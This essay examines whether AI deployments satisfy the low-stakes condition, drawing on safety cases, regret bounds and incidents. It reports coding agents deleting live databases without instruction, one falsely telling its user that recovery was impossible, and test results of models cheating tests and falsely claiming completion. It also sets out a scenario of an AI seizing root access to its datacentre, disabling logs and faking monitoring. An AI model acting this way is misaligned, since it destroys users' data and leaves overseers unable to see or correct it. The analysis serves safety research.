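# Do real AI deployments satisfy the condition that no few actions are catastrophic?

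## What does it mean that no few actions are catastrophic?

A deployed AI system makes many decisions as it answers questions, writes code, sends messages and moves files, and some of them will be bad. The low-stakes condition is the assumption that no small number of an AI's actions can cause a catastrophe before the people in charge correct the system. Several arguments for the safety of AI systems depend on this assumption, because when it holds, developers can find errors during use and train them away before they add up. If a few actions can cause a catastrophe, a system that behaves well 99.99 percent of the time may still be unacceptable. Judging whether the AI that companies and governments deployed in 2025 and 2026 meets the condition first requires an exact version of it.

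Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), set out the idea in his 2021 essay "Low-stakes alignment". Informally, a situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and mind only the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. One requirement Christiano gives is that the world's AI systems must be unable to corrupt their own training quickly, or to seize control of resources from humans. If they try, developers keep collecting data and retraining, and the behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens.

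### Why anyone wants the condition

Christiano introduced the condition to split the alignment problem in two. Daniel Ziegler, who then led a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the two halves in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). One half is oversight. People want powerful AI for work they cannot do themselves, and they often cannot tell whether such work is good, so they struggle to give the system a correct training signal. The other half is getting the system to act correctly without supervision, which remains a problem even if developers solve oversight. Judging an action correctly may take a lot of resources, and developers probably cannot do it for every action in deployment. If a handful of the system's actions can do irrecoverable damage, it has to get them right practically every time.

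Nobody has an easy method for that. Ziegler told Filan that his team had tried a toy version. A language model continued fan fiction one sentence at a time, and the team treated any sentence that introduced a new injury as a stand-in for catastrophe. They trained a classifier to filter out such sentences, paid contractors to write examples it missed, and trained it on those. He called the results a little disappointing. The extra training brought no measurable gain on ordinary inputs, and its gains against deliberate attacks were weaker than the team had hoped.

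He also described a failure that testing would tend to miss. A deceptive system could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but probably would at some point in deployment, where it takes far more actions. Suppose it misbehaves in one action in ten million. A million actions in training would have about a 10 percent chance of showing the problem, while a billion actions in deployment would include about a hundred cases. These are a nuisance if each does little damage, but if one is enough for disaster, the system is unsafe despite its good test results.

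In their conference slides for *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues define the low-stakes regime as one in which no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance. Christiano's definition is stricter because it also requires that no small group of actions be catastrophic. This matters when three or four bad actions can combine to cause a catastrophe.

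The condition frees developers from having to foresee everything. A trained system may do badly on inputs unlike those it trained on, a problem engineers call distributional shift. Christiano's remedy is online training, in which developers keep training the system during deployment on the decisions it actually makes. When a new kind of input appears, the system may handle it poorly for a while before it adapts. If each decision is low-stakes, the total harm from these periods stays small.

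In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use this condition in part of their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. They rely on online training to stop the error rate, the fraction of the AI's actions that are bad, from drifting upwards after release. They could not rely on it in a high-stakes setting. They would then need separate evidence that the system is not merely playing along during training, which they expect to be much harder to produce.

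### The formal version

Christiano's definition uses four quantities.

- T is the number of decisions. The AI receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and gives outputs y[1] to y[T].
- U[t](y) is the expected utility, meaning the value of the outcome averaged over what might happen, if someone steps in at step t, makes the AI output y, and the AI behaves as intended at every later step.
- ρ, the stake bound, is the largest possible difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between two outputs at the same step. It is the most that one decision can matter, given good behaviour ever after.
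- k, the correction latency, is the number of decisions the AI makes before training on its earlier decisions can change its behaviour.

The latency k is measured in decisions. If a system makes a million decisions a day and its developer retrains it weekly, k is about seven million.

The target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of". The shortfall is called regret. The product ρk is the most damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per decision shrinks as the deployment goes on.

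Let V be the total value at stake, let the system make a million decisions, and ignore the unspecified multiple.

| Stake bound ρ | Latency k | Damage before retraining, ρk | ρk√T for T = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶V | 100 | 10⁻⁴V | 0.1V |
| 10⁻⁶V | 1,000 | 10⁻³V | V |
| 10⁻³V | 100 | 0.1V | 100V |
| 10⁻³V | 1 | 10⁻³V | V |

In the top row no decision can cost more than a millionth of everything, and the shortfall is at most about a tenth of the total. That is a real guarantee. With ρ at a thousandth of V and the same latency, the expression comes to a hundred times everything there is to lose, which guarantees nothing. The bottom row is the one I would… 

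look at longest: even a developer who retrains after every single decision gets no guarantee when one decision can cost a thousandth of the total. Fast correction cannot make up for large stakes. An empty guarantee is not a forecast of disaster, though. The expression is an upper limit, and a system may do far better than its limit.

Christiano adds that the gap becomes small if the deployment lasts long enough relative to the stakes and to the time models need to learn. This holds when value accumulates with use, but if V is fixed, as in the table, quadrupling the number of decisions doubles the possible shortfall.

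### Where the bound comes from, and what it assumes

The total regret of a deployment is the sum of the losses from each decision. Suppose a deployment is worth 100 if every decision is as intended. The first decision loses 2 that no later good behaviour can recover, the second loses nothing, and the third loses 1. The outcome is then worth 97. In Christiano's notation, with y\*[t] for the output of the aligned model, U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]), because U is calculated assuming good behaviour from the next step on. When the losses U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) are summed over all steps, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, leaving the total regret.

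This changes a question about how a whole deployment turns out into a standard problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from cases as they arrive. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* gives the typical guarantee that, for any sequence of inputs, the total quality of the predictions will be close to that of the best fixed predictor in some class. The guarantee doesn't assume that future inputs resemble past ones.

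Christiano acknowledges that the proof works for convex losses, which neural networks do not have. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so a training method that moves steadily downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest point. He argues heuristically that if training cannot find the best model, that handicaps the aligned model in the comparison too, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with this and said he would revise his view if evidence went the other way. One commenter objected that the real alternative to a deployed AI may be a person, or some other kind of system, that would do better than the best learnable model. That seems right, and it means that an AI can have low regret in this sense even if deploying it was a bad decision.

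The larger assumption is that the objective is good. The argument supposes that developers can compute U[t](y) exactly, but they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that come to light years later. Christiano therefore aims only to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what one can know at the time. Buhl and colleagues quantify the effect of an imperfect objective. If training leaves the system wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, their bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The added term grows in proportion to T, since retraining doesn't fix errors that the training signal scores as correct. With the figures from the top row of the table and an ε′ of 1 percent, this term is only 0.01V, but by a hundred million decisions it equals the first term.

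Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and learn by trying essentially all behaviours. Such an algorithm learns that an action is ruinous by taking it. Citing such a regret bound as evidence that a deployment is low-stakes is therefore circular, because the bound already assumes low stakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) address the same problem by letting the learner ask a mentor for help instead of trying everything.

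### What "catastrophic" means

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are "not willing to let it happen even a single time". Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian, so the term covers smaller disasters than it does in ordinary speech. An action is catastrophic in this sense if it is unacceptable even when it happens very rarely and the AI behaves well the rest of the time.

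He counts a failure as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, the sort of situation people have a right to expect it to handle. A disaster that the agent had no part in does not count. He then measures a learning method by two separate numbers, the probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it earns if no such failure occurs, so that a high reward cannot make up for a catastrophe.

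Plaut, Zhu and Russell also avoid relying on averages. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and they multiply the payoffs rather than adding them as one would for a regret bound. A system with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has an excellent average payoff, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand rounds is only about 37 percent.

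Because the label depends on what people will tolerate, a deployment can fail the condition by one measure of the stakes and pass by another. The pedestrian's death is catastrophic for a carmaker and a city, but tiny compared with the value of civilisation. Anyone who claims that a deployment is low-stakes needs to say whose loss they mean and how large a loss.

### A condition on the environment

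The condition limits what an AI's actions can bring about but assumes nothing about what the AI is trying to do. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was summarising Christiano's essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested in a comment beneath it that assuming the AI is trying to optimise the true reward function would give an equally clean problem. Christiano answered that he did not know what that would mean when several reasonable extensions of the reward function fit a new input. Shah's draft had already noted that the low-stakes assumption has the advantage of being about the environment, which is an input to the problem, while the alternative is about the AI system, which is the output. Christiano agreed that this might be the core of its appeal. He wrote that a designer whose algorithm creates high stakes internally has to deal with them rather than assume them away. He conceded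 that some room for cheating remains because U depends on the training procedure.

The same model can therefore meet the condition in one job and fail it in another. A model that suggests recipe titles has few ways to do harm, but the same model with write access to a hospital's records has many. The model's abilities still matter, because a more capable system can do more with the same access. Ziegler thought that a really intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could probably cause irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions, if it tried to.

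None of these researchers claims that the condition holds in general. Shah says in his summary that he does not expect it to hold in practice and that the point is to solve an easier problem first. Buhl and colleagues argue that one tightly restricted deployment could meet the condition, but they think it probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They use the critical number Z, the smallest number of individually bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome.

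The stake bound alone can mislead, because U assumes good behaviour after the decision. Suppose an AI switches off the logs that its developers use to find errors. If it behaved well afterwards, the missing logs would do little harm, so the action barely affects ρ. But the developers can no longer correct errors they cannot see, and k may have become enormous. This is an enabling action, one that does little harm itself but removes people's ability to notice or correct later harm. Ziegler told Filan that he would count a system's behaviour as unacceptable as soon as it steers the world so that it can fail later, and that overseers have the job of catching this. A deployment therefore has to keep both ρ and k small while the AI is acting.

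A deployment can fail to satisfy the condition in at least five ways. A single action may do irreversible damage, which makes ρ large however well the AI behaves afterwards. One conversation may have the same effect indirectly, by changing what a head of government or a chief executive decides to do. Many instances, or running copies, of a model can share the same weights, so that one flaw produces thousands of bad actions before any retraining. Influence may build up gradually until people cannot take it back, which Christiano thought possible even where every individual decision is low-stakes. Harm may also result from steps that each look harmless, so the overseers mark none of them as errors and retraining has nothing to correct.

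## How would one check a given deployment?

A developer can first assess how bad a failure would be where the AI will work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends reviewing the environment and the use to decide whether they are high-stakes, then looking for failures that could spread to connected systems. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting what the AI is able and permitted to do. For some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, the playbook advises against deploying AI at all, whatever the benefits.

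A review like this can resolve the easy cases, but a developer can't use it to determine how many bad actions a deployment can tolerate. The most detailed attempt to reason about that number is part of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the safety of advanced AI. They call it a sketch because its details are hypothetical and several of the techniques it needs do not exist yet. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, co-author Pfau (2025) explained that the team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller ones so that many researchers can work on them at once. The low-stakes condition is one of these smaller claims.

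### The setting

An AI company runs two copies of a slightly superhuman language model to help with its own research. The first copy, the oracle, answers researchers' questions and helps them plan. It cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The second copy is a research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one to three working weeks to answer. The agent may use the datacentre in any way for a fixed period, say 12 hours, and then returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

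The company trains both copies through debate. Two AI debaters argue over whether an answer or action is right, a model that imitates human judges picks the winner, and the debaters are rewarded accordingly. Training continues during deployment, where every action is debated and the agent is retrained every k steps. The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a specially trained checker debates it several times. The developers use the paper only if it is judged true every time.

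Buhl and colleagues think this setting is plausibly low-stakes. The agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the datacentre, and the resets limit how many coordinated actions it can take. They also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman, so their conclusion depends on the AI's capabilities as well as its environment.

### The fourth claim

The safety case has four main claims. The first three are meant to show that the agent's error rate is at most ε and stays there during deployment. The fourth is that an agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

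To support it, Buhl and colleagues list three ways the agent could do harm. It could produce false research, smuggle out malicious code with its results, or escape from the datacentre. They work through only the first, which they call research sabotage. They argue first that sabotage needs at least Z bad actions, such as faking data, setting up a misleading experiment or leaving a bug in the code, and second that an agent with error rate ε will not take that many in one run.

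They also treat every remaining error as the choice of a maximally competent adversary. They do this because a scheming agent, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, might err in places the judges cannot see, and nobody knows where those places are.

The sketch gives no figures, so suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.001. The expected number of bad actions is then 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If actions go wrong independently, the number of bad actions follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities.

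| Z | Chance of at least Z bad actions in one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% |
| 3 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.34% |
| 30 | about 1 in 4 million |
| 50 | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The agent is equally reliable in every row. If sabotage takes three bad actions, the deployment fails the test almost every time, and if it takes 50, the danger from independent errors is negligible. Overestimating Z by a factor of three can make a chance of about one in two look like one in several million.

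The deployment's Z is the smallest Z among the three kinds of harm. If a single malicious file could do unacceptable damage, then Z is 1, however hard it is to fake a paper. Keeping the chance of even one bad action below 1 percent per run would then require an ε of about one in a million.

The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because many of a real agent's bad actions would be ordinary blunders, such as misreading a graph, that don't contribute to any plot. If only one bad action in a hundred helped towards sabotage, the expected number of such actions would be 0.1, and the chance of three or more would fall to about 1 in 6,500. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges err less when the error is more severe, so that the mistakes they let through are inconsequential, but they offer this as a hope and do not rely on it.

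### How well can anyone know ε?

The tiny figures at the bottom of the table are valid only if errors are independent. If all we know is that a run averages ten bad actions, the chance of 50 or more is at most 20 percent. An agent that makes 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others still averages ten per run, and its chance of 50 or more is the full 20 percent.

An agent whose errors share a cause behaves more like this second agent. One misunderstanding at the start of a run can spoil hundreds of later steps, and a scheming agent would have a reason to bunch its errors together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is safe, but all ten rest on one mistaken assumption about how such models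 behave. Together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would be, and anyone who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

Retraining helps only if it happens soon enough. If an unfamiliar kind of problem makes the agent go wrong in one action out of five, and the developers retrain it every 500 actions, the agent takes about 100 bad actions before each retraining, which is more than any Z in the table.

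The value of ε is also uncertain. If ε is 0.005 instead of 0.001, the chance of at least 50 bad actions rises from less than 1 in 10¹⁸ to slightly over one half. A developer who gives a 1 percent probability to the higher value should therefore put the overall chance at about 0.5 percent. Uncertainty about ε matters far more here than random variation between runs, which is a good reason to use probability distributions for ε and Z, as Buhl and colleagues recommend.

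Their approach to ε is mostly theoretical. They want a proof that honest answers win the debate game, and evidence that training has reached the point where neither debater can do better. That evidence requires assurance that the model is not holding back strategies that would earn more reward, and they say that nobody currently knows how to get that assurance.

A developer could instead test the agent on representative actions. If checkers find no errors in 3,000 of them, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that ε is below 0.001. Having the same confidence that ε is below one in a million takes about three million checked actions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a released system receives far more inputs than its tests covered, so developers may have to estimate the severity of its worst failures without having seen any.

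Testing also relies on the agent behaving the same way when it is not being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls a naïve safety case for a coding assistant. The case assumes even odds that the assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would write vulnerable code in 1 percent of tasks, independently each time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned drop below 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would also pass all 1,000, so its clean record would be almost no evidence that it is safe.

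Evidence from existing models also gives reason to doubt that error rates on hard work will be very low. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These tasks are chosen to provoke such behaviour, so the figures don't estimate ε for ordinary work. But a research agent will meet problems it cannot solve, and an average over easy steps may hide how it behaves on them.

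### Where does Z come from?

Nobody can measure Z by letting an agent sabotage real research and counting the steps. Buhl and colleagues propose threat modelling, in which experts list the ways the agent could cause harm and work out what each would require. They also want expert input on whether the list is complete.

The repeated debates over the finished paper are supposed to make sabotage harder and so raise Z. Suppose one debate misses a false paper 10 percent of the time. Five independent debates would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if the misses come from a blind spot the judges share, all five debates fail together, 10 percent of the time. Repetition removes careless misses, but an agent that knows the blind spot can still exploit it.

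A practical test could at least show that Z is small. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. If the first team succeeds with four bad actions, then Z is at most four. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that Z is large, because a more capable agent might find a plan the team missed.

That possibility grows during the deployment. Buhl and colleagues list several defeaters of their own safety case, meaning possible facts that would undermine its argument. One is that online training may make the agent more capable, which could let it achieve sabotage with fewer actions than the experts assumed. A Z estimated on the first day can therefore be too high a month later. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI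 Safety Decisions*, also treat growth in capability within the period that a claim covers as a challenge. Their worked case is a robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. Another defeater is that the agent may mislead with subtle but technically true statements, which a count of errors would miss.

### What is one action?

Z, ε and n all count actions, but Buhl and colleagues don't specify what an action is. For a language model, a developer could count each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action, each tool call (such as running a program or editing a file), or each whole 12-hour run that ends in a paper.

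If the unit is the run, then n and Z are both 1, and the chance of disaster is the chance that the agent returns a harmful paper that passes the checks. That may be worth estimating, but the argument that harm takes many actions no longer applies. If the unit is the token, Z may be in the thousands, which makes the deployment sound safer even though nothing about it has changed. The tokens in a malicious line of code also go wrong together, so a calculation that treats them as independent will give a probability that is far too small.

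Tool calls seem the natural compromise as the unit of action, although one call may read a file while another starts a script that carries out a thousand operations. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes. This could count as one bad action or more than four million, depending on the unit.

A better rule, based on the training process, is to count whatever the judges assess and the developers train on. If they assess each tool call, then ε is the fraction of tool calls that are bad, and Z must also be measured in tool calls. Comparing Z between two deployments is therefore misleading unless both use the same unit. Judges who look at small steps may miss the harm that the steps add up to, while judges who look at whole runs see more but can't object until the work is finished.

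### Why one run is not the whole deployment

The fourth claim is about a single run, but a company would make hundreds. If Z is 20, each run has a 0.34 percent chance of containing enough bad actions. With two runs a day, the chance that at least one run in a year contains enough is about 92 percent, even if every run is perfectly isolated from the others.

If errors add up from run to run, the risk is much higher. With Z at 50, one run is almost certain to stay below the threshold. After five runs, or two and a half days, the expected total is 50, so the chance of having passed the threshold is about one half. The resets account for this difference. Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument works only if runs are isolated and cannot coordinate, and they list interference with the resetting mechanism as a defeater.

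A reset also clears only the datacentre. Researchers outside it have already read the papers and perhaps built on them. Pfau worries about a model whose answers each look reasonable but gradually prepare a company's code for later backdoors. Wiping the machine that wrote those answers does not change the code the company has already adopted.

The developers must also keep to the plan. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external verification of this, and note that the agent itself might disable online training. One commenter on the forum version, published by UK AISI, thought the set-up would be subverted somehow, for instance by an AI that persuades people to let it out. Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim was "the weakest part" of the sketch and that the team had not sufficiently stressed the danger that the set-up would not be upheld. She described that part as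 a stop-gap, because the team wanted to move on to high-stakes settings, but she was more optimistic than the commenter that developers could manage these problems for a useful period.

Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes claim will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. If it does, the third claim also fails, because it relies on online training. One possible remedy is to have the system generate many candidate actions and to screen them before it carries any out. Buhl and colleagues think this might restore the third claim but would only partly restore the fourth.

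### Objections from safety engineering

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades, and some of them are unhappy with how AI researchers have adopted the idea. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment and amount to saying that the developer found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. Buhl and colleagues' fourth claim holds up fairly well against this objection because it rests on two design decisions, the offline datacentre and the resets, and not on the agent having passed a test.

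Their criticism of how AI researchers define hazards is more damaging. Z cannot be given a value until someone specifies which outcomes are unacceptable. The sketch counts producing false research as sabotage, but a false paper that wastes a week is much less serious than one that convinces a company to release a dangerous model, and the two may require different numbers of bad actions. Feakins and colleagues would also have a named person or organisation decide whether to accept the remaining risk, which here would mean taking responsibility for the 0.34 percent.

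The evidence for a threat model can be weak, as a review of another safety case shows. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly because this would take the stealth of a top human expert. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, for which the company cited "threat modelling and examples". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the company's paper supported this premise with only a short paragraph of analogy, and gave no formal threat model or worked examples.

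The reviewers answered with two counter-examples. A faulty deployment at Knight Capital cost more than $460 million, and a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In each case, one accepted change was enough to cause the damage. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither company resembles an offline datacentre that exports only papers, and the incidents do not prove that Z is 1 there. They do show that Z can be 1 wherever an AI can push changes to widely used systems, so a developer has to demonstrate that Z is large.

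The closest thing to a reply from the institute's team is the later paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which is about automated alignment research in general and does not defend the fourth claim. They concede a good deal, arguing that a safety assessment can mislead even if every piece of evidence in it is correct, because people combine the pieces as though they were independent. They suggest a possible remedy from safety engineering, the Bayesian belief network, which maps how uncertainties depend on one another. For the research agent, such a network would include the causes that many bad actions share, such as a flaw in the weights or a blind spot in the judges. Most of the probability of 50 bad actions in one run would then come from those causes, and the figure of 1 in 10¹⁸ would apply only if none of them were present.

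## Can a single action do irreversible damage?

An AI agent can destroy something that nobody can restore, such as the only copy of a company's accounts. It can also take an enabling action, which destroys nothing but removes people's power to correct the agent later. The evidence on destruction is fairly direct, because agents in ordinary use have already deleted a good deal of people's data. Enabling actions are harder to assess because the main argument about them concerns future systems and the closest real cases come from safety tests that went wrong.

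### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The deletion happened during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. In a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work", and he recovered the data.

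The agent's false report could have done Lemkin more harm than the deletion did, because if he had believed it and started again from nothing, he would have made a recoverable loss permanent. He suspected that the agent either made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed. Either way, people should not rely on an agent's own account of the damage it has done. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never be possible, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

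A similar case in April 2026 came closer to permanent loss. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and associated backups of PocketOS, an American startup whose software runs car-rental businesses. It did so with a single request to Railway, the hosting company. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted some clients' operations, and the business lost in that time could not be regained. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder announced on 27 April that it had.

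Railway gives its account of the incident in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. It decided, without being told to, that deleting a database would help. It used Railway's programming interface, which ran deletions immediately and gave the customer no way to undo them. Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, and the customer could cancel them during that time. Railway also keeps offsite backups in case of hardware failure or natural disaster.

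The stake bound ρ counts only lasting losses, so its value for the deletion at PocketOS depended on the route, even with the same agent, model and database. A deletion through the dashboard would have had a ρ close to zero, provided that somebody noticed within two days. Through the programming interface, ρ was the value of the data minus whatever the backups could restore. Testing the model would not have revealed this difference, because it came entirely from how Railway had built its service.

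Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion. That suits a business like PocketOS, whose clients notice at once when the software stops, but it would do less for an archive that somebody opens once a month, because the delay could end before anyone noticed the deletion.

Backups can also fail, and a Swedish television production may have lost a finished season that way later in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a story from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the completed edit. The raw footage survived, so the team can edit the season again, but the broadcaster has moved the premiere from November to 2027. The broadcaster blames "the human factor" and a failed backup. Its programme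 director did not rule out AI involvement, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. If Aftonbladet's sources are right, this is the clearest permanent loss among these cases, but it also has the weakest evidence that an AI was responsible.

Deleted data can sometimes be recovered by ordinary means. A law professor lost a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to update page numbers, then recovered them from the file-storage service Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cases like these reach the press because they make good stories, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents delete data or how often it is recovered.

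None of these losses was a catastrophe for a country or even an industry, though a small company that permanently lost its only database might reasonably call it one. The damage was limited because each agent could delete only what one customer or one production company had stored. The faulty CrowdStrike update was also a single change, but it did far more damage because it went to millions of computers. An agent with permission to make that sort of change would have a much larger ρ than the agent at PocketOS, even if it were more careful.

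### Taking control of the machines

People can begin repairs once a deletion has happened, but an enabling action, such as gaining root access (complete administrative control of a computer), can do most of its damage later, while people don't know that anything needs repair. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter* (2022) that a typical catastrophic action would be of this second kind.

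In his story, an AI company has a powerful and useful system that still needs human researchers. The AI hides a weakness in some of the code its datacentre uses, which lets it take control of the computers it runs on and alter what the staff see when they check them. The researchers keep improving the AI for about a month, unaware that some of what they see is fake. The AI becomes strong enough to act openly, by securing its datacentres and building factories, only after that month.

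Shlegeris contrasts this with a story in which an AI invents molecular nanotechnology and pays a stranger to make the first components. Inventing that technology would be an extraordinary scientific achievement, while taking over existing computers is relatively easy. He calls such a takeover a zero-sum action because it moves control from people to the AI without creating anything of value.

The difference matters for a puzzle that Shlegeris says confuses people. If an AI could take over the world in one action, and its overseers could reliably recognise catastrophic actions, they could ask it for a few enormously helpful actions, check each one, and be safe. Shlegeris answers that he is assuming a precarious situation, not such a powerful AI. In that situation, a few small changes make people lose a lot of control, and the AI builds up its power over many later actions.

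People can correct the AI through retraining only until it takes control of the machines. For the low-stakes condition, the critical number Z is therefore close to one, even though the rest of the plan, including the month of hidden growth, might take thousands of bad actions.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that Shlegeris's focus on the AI's own datacentre was too narrow. An AI might break into another server, persuade a stranger to buy computing power for it, convince a researcher that it should have more resources, or threaten someone who could supply them. Shlegeris accepted almost all of these and said they fitted his point that the AI takes a resource from someone and uses it to stop people from observing or interfering. He later wished he had mentioned escape from the datacentre alongside control of it, and a year afterwards he thought the two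 were about equally likely.

Habryka also doubted that the AI would have to steal anything, since it might trade for computing power. Shlegeris replied that this depends on whose money it spends. If it spends capital that its creators gave it, it is still taking resources from them. An AI that made a ten-trillion-dollar invention and spent the proceeds would be a different case, but he expected an AI to take its creators' resources first because that would be easier.

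Two other objections are harder to answer. Habryka thought that the most likely catastrophe would begin with a reckless developer who had already given the AI practically full control of its datacentre and would put it in charge of its own training. If so, the developer, not the AI, takes the step that makes the catastrophe possible. The deployment then fails the condition before the AI has done anything wrong, and checking the AI's actions for an attempted takeover would not reveal that failure.

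His remaining objection was that solving this problem would leave a bigger one. A much more capable AI could kill nearly everyone directly, for example with a biological weapon or by launching nuclear missiles, so he thought it wrong to call the datacentre case the prototype. Shlegeris answered that he was using "catastrophic" in its technical sense and was asking what danger remains once overseers can judge actions correctly. He argued that if an AI still under control could do something so powerful in one action, its overseers could instead use it for a few world-saving actions that they had checked. He concluded that little of the risk he had in mind comes from such powerful single actions.

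His reply assumes that overseers can judge every action correctly, and that an AI able to do great harm in one step can also do a comparable amount of good in one step. Nobody yet has such overseers, and the second assumption may be false because a weapon can be much easier to make than a defence against it. Habryka therefore seems right that direct harm remains a separate danger for very capable systems. But he agreed that the control problem has to be solved first, and that problem is more pressing for the systems of 2025 and 2026.

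### Why the stake bound misses it

Christiano does not work through an example like Shlegeris's, but by his definition, an AI taking control of its datacentre should have little effect on ρ, just as an AI switching off its logs has little effect. If the AI then behaved as intended, it would tell the staff what it had done, give back control and help them close the security gap. The lasting loss might be a few days of repair work. Judged by ρ alone, the deletion at PocketOS could look worse than the takeover, which Shlegeris treats as the model of a catastrophe.

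The damage increases the correction latency k. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay pointed out that an AI controlling the datacentre would also control its training signal, so it could behave in ways that training would otherwise have corrected. Monitoring systems in the same datacentre would also be unable to intervene. Developers might keep training the AI and believe that all was well, but they would be using records and scores that it had chosen. In that case k has no limit, so the bound ρk√T has no limit either, however small ρ is.

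Suppose one decision can destroy at most a billionth of V, the total value at stake, and the AI makes a million decisions a day. If developers retrain it every week, it can do at most 0.007V of damage before they correct it. If correction stops working, the maximum damage rises to 0.03V after a month and reaches V after about a thousand days.

Things could go wrong much faster than that, because the stakes of each decision can rise during the deployment. ρ has to cover every decision the AI makes, including those it makes after it has gained power. In Shlegeris's story, the AI can do far more with one decision at the end of the month than at the beginning, so a developer's estimate of ρ from the first day would be out of date by then.

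An AI that takes control of its datacentre is arguably not a counterexample to the definition. Christiano's formula takes k as given, and his informal version requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from people. The takeover breaks that requirement, so the guarantee never applied. The practical danger is that a reviewer who estimates how much harm each possible action would do if everything went well afterwards will mark the takeover as nearly harmless.

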